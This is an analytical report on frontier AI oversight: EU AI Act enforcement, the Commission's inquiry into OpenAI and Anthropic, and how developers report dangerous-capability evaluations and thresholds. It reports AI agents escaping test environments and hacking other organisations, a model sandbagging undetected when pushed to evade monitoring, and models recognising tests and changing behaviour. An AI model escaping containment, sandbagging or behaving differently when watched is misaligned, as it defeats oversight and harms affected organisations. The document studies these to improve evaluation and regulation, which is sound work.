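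### The model report, outside evaluators and incidents

The model report covers one model and goes to the AI Office. The company uses it to describe the measures and processes it carried out, so the report's content depends on the risk assessment that the code requires before the model goes on the market. Samwald and colleagues divide that assessment into four steps: the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again.

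Besides testing the model, a company must gather other evidence, such as past incidents and the abilities of competing models. It must then work out how harm could happen and estimate the risk. After release, it must keep monitoring the model. This partly addresses the evaluation gap, since real use can reveal dangers that tests missed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code requires a company to base its decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether it judged the risks acceptable. That is close to the question California's legislature dropped in 2025, about why a developer decided to release a model. The company still picks the criteria, though. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these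 as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would expose such choices without dictating them. Her objection is a little too strong for companies that signed the code, because they have to justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office. But companies can justify quite different criteria, and outsiders have no good way to compare them.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the evaluators should get access to the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip outside evaluation if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception is more worrying, since a company in a hurry may not search very hard.

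The *EU AI Act* requires the developer to report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". Samwald and colleagues add that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. They also want companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident.

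### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent are not on the list.

The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, according to the code, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the law.

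A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties. Under *Article 55*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, unless it follows an approved European standard. The Act doesn't list which documents would be enough. Meta, which refused to sign, has said that it would work with the AI Office to keep compliance "practical, interoperable and genuinely useful", according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), but that statement doesn't specify what it will hand over. Refusing may mean more work for Meta, because the AI Office can ask a non-signatory to justify its whole approach from the beginning. But the public can't check whether the alternative is as demanding as the code, because the Act keeps these documents confidential too.

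### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office depended on cooperation. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had agreed only in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, which had been asking for months. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

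For companies with turnover above €500 million, the percentage sets the maximum fine, because 3% of their turnover exceeds €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Commission can therefore fine a company for refusing to answer without first proving that its model is dangerous.

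*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how an evaluation works. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is sensible, because a developer that saw the test questions could train a model to answer them correctly.

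The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they have had with a developer in the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This protects the result from bias but could leave fewer experts to choose from, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned by working with the companies that build them.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Otherwise it must give the company at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

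Staffing limits the AI Office more immediately than its legal powers do. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, but most of these are academics with other jobs.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers whose models have systemic risk also got questions on Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler says undersold the contents.

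Its harder questions concern the summer's breaches, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Reuters reported that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by July 31 (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in Foo). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

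Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has said in general terms that the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the office wants to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company that has had no escape could simply answer yes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed failures, so they have to explain what went wrong or what they have changed.

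The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The answer may determine whether the Commission has a case.

### Does the research exemption block the inquiry?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how these rules apply to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test.

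Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes during development. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not police testing as such. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that has customers in the EU.

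Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Scannell's side can reply that the article covers only general-purpose models as the Act defines them, and that the definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market. On that reading, a developer has to consider the risks of development only for a model that it eventually sells.

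The Commission could also argue that the rules cover an unreleased model that a company's staff use every day. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception covers some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk. The argument is weaker for a model that has only been tested.

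Scannell's reading of the exemption is closer to what legislators had in mind in 2024, and he is probably right that they never pictured an agent breaking out of a test. But the Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, since the hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. A court may have to choose between them. Either way, the exemption is a poor reason not to answer questions, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and the AI Office can reasonably ask how they test and contain those models.

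On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would test the exemption directly. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission has not announced proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

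The Commission also has to consider that a large fine on an American AI developer could lead President Trump to threaten tariffs. He threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

The European and Californian systems differ most in who reads the answers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
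|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million | No minimum revenue |
| Framework | Public, with permitted redactions | Unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| Forecast of when models will reach the next risk tier | Not required | Required by the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

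The argument for disclosing to a regulator is that companies will be franker. Officials are bound to secrecy and can fine a developer for a misleading answer, so it has less reason to be vague with them than with journalists and rivals. The inquiry into the summer's breaches supports part of this argument, because the AI Office could demand more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, while a member of the public who found either company's account too thin could only complain.

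The same inquiry also shows the drawback of keeping the answers confidential. Outsiders know the general topics of the questions from Virkkunen's speeches and press reports, but they don't know what the companies replied. If the replies are evasive and the Commission doesn't pursue the matter, perhaps to avoid a trade dispute, outsiders won't be able to tell. Independent scientists also can't point out that a test was badly designed if only the AI Office has read the description. Their help would be useful, because the office has only about 40 safety staff to cover every advanced model on the European market.

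The implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, lets the Commission make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version of the document with the secrets removed. The Commission can also disclose information that the company calls confidential if a higher interest requires it. But these rules apply to documents gathered for formal proceedings that could end in a fine, so they do little to limit secrecy in routine reports on models that have caused no problems.

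For catastrophic risks, showing a regulator everything is more useful than showing the public a summary, provided the regulator has enough staff and is willing to act. Outsiders can't verify either condition when the files are confidential, which is a good reason to require some publication as well. Companies that operate in both California and the EU already face both systems, which work better together. If a developer blacks out part of the framework it publishes for California, the AI Office can still read the passage and judge whether the company had a good reason to hide it.

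## What can the model do, and how was it tested?

Californian readers and European regulators depend on developers to describe their own tests, and some descriptions are very short. When Meta released Llama 3.1, its public account of testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was a single sentence: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" with the model. "Uplift" means the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from existing tools, such as a search engine. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that readers can't tell whether Meta tested the model with its safeguards on or off. Readers also don't know what Meta asked the model to do, or how much help would have counted as meaningful.

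### How a dangerous-capability test works

A tester starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse the AI, what they want to do and where it could help them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than undergraduate science degrees, who want to make a dangerous pathogen but lack the laboratory skills. A developer should therefore say who it is worried about and which obstacle the model could remove for them. Otherwise, readers may apply a result to the wrong people. If a developer tested only whether the model could get a beginner through basic laboratory work, it could truthfully report that the model failed, even though the same model might save a trained virologist months of work.

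The tester then needs a task. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a safer task that takes similar skills, such as finding the mistake in a description of a virology experiment. Many use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Others set agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. It is fair to ask testers what they had the model do, how many times, and whether they can share an example. In a multiple-choice test, a model can gain marks by ruling out implausible options, so its score may be a poor guide to how well it would do if it had to write the answer itself.

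Elicitation means bringing out the model's full ability. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools and extra time, let it make several attempts and sometimes train it further. They should report which version they tested, what they did to get the best performance and which safeguards were on. A model that refuses half the questions will get a low score whatever it knows. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of elicitation with a made-up example in which a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more time and the best of five attempts. They also cite research from 2023 in which single techniques of this kind raised real models' scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

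A simple key is enough to mark multiple-choice answers, but longer answers need a human expert or a second AI model to judge them. Developers should report who marked the answers and how often the markers agreed, because a marking guide that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar units will make a capable model look weak. Researchers have also found that AI markers sometimes recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably.

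A score of 60% means little unless readers know how people do on the same test, so testers often look for a human baseline. The developer should say who took the test, how they scored, and how much time and pay they got. "Expert" could mean a professor of virology or a recent chemistry graduate. If the experts were rushed or badly paid, they probably scored lower than they could have, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Unlike most omissions, leaving out the time and pay can therefore count against the developer.

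Finally, the developer has to interpret the results. As with a release decision, it should say what result would have changed its conclusion and when it wrote that down. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it decided the score was acceptable only after seeing it. The developer should also say how long its safety staff had to consider the results, because in some past releases they had only days or even hours. How it should respond to a worrying result depends on its danger thresholds.

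### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues turned questions like these into a checklist called STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six categories. No test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only to human graders, some only to automated ones, and others depend on whether the test has a human baseline.

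| Category | Criteria | What a full answer includes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model and why the test suits it; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what marked the answers, how, and with how much agreement |
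| Model elicitation | 3 | The versions tested and how they compare with the released one; the safeguards in place and how hard testers tried to get round them; the prompts, tools and limits on time or length |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under different conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and how they worked; or why there were none, and what to compare the score with instead |
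| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence behind it; what would have overturned it; a forecast of near-term improvement; the time available before release; any notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum standard and a full one. For example, a developer meets the minimum for one criterion by reporting a margin of error, but for full credit it must also report how many times it ran the test. All the information must be in the model report itself, so readers don't have to look for it in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

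Some of these details could help an attacker. A developer can leave them out without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the model report.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a badly designed test in full detail, although that detail would let readers see that the test was bad. Total scores should also be read with care, because every criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the developer meets only the minimum. A developer earns as much for stating the number of questions as for saying what evidence would have changed its conclusion, even though the second is far more informative.

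### How three companies' reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, and all three then settled any differences. They also gave the companies a chance to object. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which didn't exist when the companies published their reports.

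STREAM has 23 criteria, counting alternative criteria once. Sixteen were each at least partly met by some company for some test, and eight of those were fully met. Each company met far fewer for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. So much of what each company left out was information a competitor had already published about its own tests, which makes it hard to argue that the details were too dangerous or too valuable to share.

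No company met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how the results would combine to put the model at a higher risk level.

Reed and colleagues also show how missing details can mislead. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When they added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test.

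OpenAI also used the easier version of that virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Its new model, o3, scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that designed the test, later ran both models on the version that requires them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI didn't warn readers that the easier format might fail to show progress. This wasn't concealment, since OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended version.

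Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example question. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure, which are very different abilities. A single question with the sensitive words blacked out would have made this clear.

These three reports came from some of the most open companies, so the industry average was probably worse. They are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

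### Gaps in the wider record

Reporting is also poor outside weapons tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The missing setting was usually the maximum length of the model's answers or the "temperature", which controls how random they are.

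Developers disclosed fewer of their basic test settings than outsiders did. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers had supplied none of the settings, while the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them on average. This suggests that outsiders' results are a little easier to check, though 16.6% is also low.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% warning level in 94 of 181 cases. This doesn't necessarily mean that half of the single reports are wrong, because people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first result. Still, a developer's score for its own model is weak evidence if the settings aren't published and the test hasn't been repeated.

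Another of the study's headline figures is less reliable. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items on the researchers' list, the equivalent of 3 out of 28. But much of the information about documentation came from a separate catalogue, which had matching entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A well-documented benchmark could therefore get a low score just because the catalogue doesn't include it.

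### Is 62% below expert level?

Suppose that a developer gives its model 100 questions and the model gets 62 right. Experts average 65% on the same test, and the developer reports that the model is "below expert level". The 100 questions are only a sample of those that the developer could have asked, and another 100 might have suited the model better or worse. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary for this reason. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions:

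SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which is between 9 and 10 percentage points here. The model's true accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be from about 52% to 72%. The experts' 65% is well inside that range, so the developer hasn't shown that the model is below expert level. It hasn't shown that the model is at expert level either, but the top of the range matters most for a safety claim, and it is above the experts' score.

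The developer would need about 1,000 questions to establish a three-point gap, even if it knew the experts' average exactly, which it usually won't. In an example of good reporting written by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 imaginary experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, which is about as uncertain as the model's own score. Running the same 100 questions ten times would help only partly, because it averages out random variation in the model's answers to each question but doesn't add new questions. A score of 62% on a test with 33 questions, like Anthropic's, would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

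In spring 2025, no company's report on the virology test gave both expert scores and confidence intervals. Google left out the expert scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the confidence intervals.

The calculation also leaves out poor elicitation. If the testers used weak prompts, the model's real ability could be well above 72%, and adding more questions would not correct for that.

### Testing with and without safeguards

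Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report test results from both before and after they apply safeguards (pre- and post-mitigation). Pre-mitigation results show what someone could do with the model if they stole it or found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round its safeguards, while post-mitigation results show how well the safeguards work when people use the released version.

To show how the two results fit together, Bowen and colleagues measured four models' dangerous knowledge and their compliance with unsafe requests. They tested knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. To test compliance, they had an AI model rewrite these questions as open-ended requests like those an attacker might make, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. They set cut-offs at 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance.

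| | Complied with less than 20% of dangerous requests | Complied with more than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy above 60%** | o1: could be safe to offer through the company's own servers, if nobody can steal the model or train away its safeguards | GPT-4o: needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| **Accuracy below 60%** | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro: could be safe even if anyone can download them | No model: could be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before its successor becomes more capable |

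GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% for accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with no more than 15%. A developer that reported only accuracy would have made the two models look equally risky. Reporting only compliance would have been just as misleading, because o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance rates, but of those three only o1 was above the accuracy cut-off.

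These results shouldn't guide any decision today. The models are long out of date, and Bowen and colleagues call the cut-offs arbitrary in their research summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). If they had set the accuracy cut-off at 80%, all four models would have counted as acceptable. They also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the released models to answer. The sample was small too. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 15% has an interval of roughly 4% to 26%, calculated as before, and that range includes the cut-off.

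Safeguards are worth testing even on a model that can't help anyone make a weapon. Whether that model refuses to try hardly matters, but companies often use similar safeguards on the next one, which may be much more capable, and it is better to find weaknesses while failure is still harmless. Relying only on a model's refusals is more dangerous than relying only on its lack of capability, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

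Developers also can't assume the version without safeguards will perform best. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Training the model not to refuse may have made it slightly worse at other things. This is another reason to test both versions and report both scores.

Saying which safeguards were on during testing is particularly important now that companies offer the same model with different protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A biology score for "the model" would be useless to a reader who didn't know which version Anthropic had tested.

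### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Even a careful benchmark measures what a model can answer, which may be different from what a person can do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters) switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

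Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

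Models seem much more useful when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The studies used different tasks and measurements, so their results can't be compared precisely. But a developer that had run only the computer tests would probably have overestimated how much its model could help a beginner in a real laboratory.

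This may be partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences when participants had to assemble DNA, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Some participants also didn't make full use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

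The trial does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

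A developer could therefore say truthfully that the trial found "no significant uplift", and readers could easily take this to mean that there was none. The range and the step-by-step results would give them a much better idea of the risk. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attempt. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now well over a year old.

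Trials like this need their own reporting rules because STREAM covers only benchmarks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that no existing standard fully addresses the problems these trials face, such as models that change quickly and participants who differ in their skill with AI. Both problems affected Hong and colleagues' trial. Two new models came out while it was running, and participants were free to use them. A developer reporting such a trial should say exactly which models participants used and when.

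### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can rule out a dangerous capability only if a model could fail it, and the best models now do extremely well on many older tests. SecureBio assessed pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over about a week in April 2026, with a biological content filter turned off. The model beat every human expert's score on tests of expert-level biology knowledge, so those tests can't measure how far it exceeds the experts or provide reassurance about its capabilities. Its results on agentic tasks were also strong but less conclusive.

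Software tests have the same problem. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading detailed instructions and choosing poor measures of success, and partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

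By the autumn, evaluators were relying even more on what developers told them. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence was a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, an interview with a researcher, and the model's strong performance on one task. METR disclosed this and added that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

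Developers should say whether any score on a test could have shown that the model lacked the dangerous ability. If no score could, the test may still be useful for comparing models, but it shouldn't count as evidence of safety. The developer then has to rely on harder tasks, trials with real people or expert judgement, and should say which it used.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned much more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Its internal activity also seemed to differ between tests and real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour so far but thought the trend worth watching.

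Anthropic has since found more signs of evaluation awareness in a newer model, Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a blogger who writes as cheema, discusses the results. Investigators looked inside the model during automated tests of its behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

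cheema's complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is a fair criticism, because readers can't do much with the 43%. If the model only became more careful about formatting its answers, the tests are still informative. If it refused to cheat because it thought somebody was watching, they may be badly misleading. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the figure at all, since a developer that never looked would have nothing awkward to report.

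The main worry in tests of dangerous capabilities is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI pushed its GPT-6 Astra model to evade monitoring in September 2026, the model could sandbag in tests without being detected. A developer therefore can't rule out sandbagging just because its monitors found none, although this result doesn't show that the model sandbags when nobody prompts it to.

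Developers should report how often a model recognised that it was being tested, how they checked, and how its behaviour changed when it did. The change in behaviour is the hardest of these to measure but the most important. A developer could start by running more and less realistic versions of the same test and comparing the results. If the model behaves much worse in the more realistic version, readers should give little weight to its good behaviour in the less realistic one.

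### The assumptions behind a conclusion

Even a well-reported conclusion depends on assumptions that the tests can't verify. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as capable of helping to make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It says Opus 5.5 is less able to replace scarce human experts because it shares several weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, out of the higher category. This is much better than Meta's single sentence, because readers can see the reasoning and disagree with it. For example, a team that already has one good expert might be able to make up for the model's weaknesses. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how likely such a team is, which a biology test can't measure.

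Developers should state at least these assumptions where a conclusion depends on them:

- The test is similar enough to the dangerous activity.
- Attackers won't get much more out of the model than the testers did.
- The model didn't hold back.
- The released version is no more capable than the one the developer tested.
- Attackers don't have skills or equipment that would make up for the model's weaknesses.

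Each assumption should come with the evidence for it and an estimate of how much the conclusion would change if it were wrong. Anthropic does some of this in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which breaks its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, so readers who reject one can work out which conclusions depend on it. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

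The assumption about attackers is the most likely to become outdated, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to predict how much a model's performance could improve over the next three to six months. For models that anyone can download, they also want a forecast for the next 12 to 24 months, because the developer can't withdraw those models once they are released.

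## What level of capability is too dangerous, and what happens then?

A test result matters only if somebody acts on it. Many developers therefore publish danger thresholds in an if-then form: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the company will protect it in a certain way. A complete threshold has four parts:

- the capability that would be too dangerous without extra protection;
- the test, and the result on it, that would show that a model has the capability;
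- the safeguard that the company must then have in place;
- what the company will do if that safeguard isn't ready.

Companies tend to be vaguest about the last part, which is also the most expensive for them, since it can mean delaying a product.

### What happened when Astra reached a threshold

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

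A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only the goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

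By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections and with limits on who could use the most powerful cyber tools.

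OpenAI had written this threshold down long before, admitted within a day that a model might have reached it, and stopped work even though doing so hurt the company. The threshold's own effect is harder to judge, because OpenAI had also paused some work after another of its unreleased models had just hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also made the final judgement itself, releasing Astra 27 days after the first announcement on the basis of safeguards it had designed and approved.

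Not every developer has promised this much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. The comparison is still a useful guide to the field, but Anthropic and Google have since replaced the policies it covers.

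### Thresholds on capability and thresholds on risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do without safeguards, while a risk threshold is based on how much harm is likely given the safeguards, the users and the attackers.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 50 people a year would try to make a biological weapon, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. A new model raises that chance to 1 in 1,000 for anyone who can get its help, and its safeguards stop 90% of them from getting it. The expected number of successful attacks a year is:

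- without the model: 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005;
- with the model and no safeguards: 50 × 0.001 = 0.05;
- with the model and its safeguards: (5 × 0.001) + (45 × 0.0001) = 0.0095.

The model makes attackers ten times as likely to succeed, which puts it past any sensible capability threshold. It is less clear whether the risk is acceptable. If 50 people would try an attack, the model adds about one successful attack every 220 years with its safeguards, or one every 22 years without them. If 500 people would try, it adds about one every 22 years even with its safeguards.

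Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse a model, so a company that relies only on a risk threshold can get almost any answer by choosing its assumptions. A capability threshold is easier to check, but it doesn't distinguish a model that anyone can download from one behind strong filters. Companies therefore tend to use capability to decide when to examine a model more closely, and a judgement about the remaining risk to decide whether to release it. The EU's code of practice, which METR quotes, similarly requires companies to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached.

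### How three companies' thresholds compare

The table gives the current thresholds from the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. For OpenAI, it uses the top two of the three tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. In biology, these tiers have the same wording as High and Critical.

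| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
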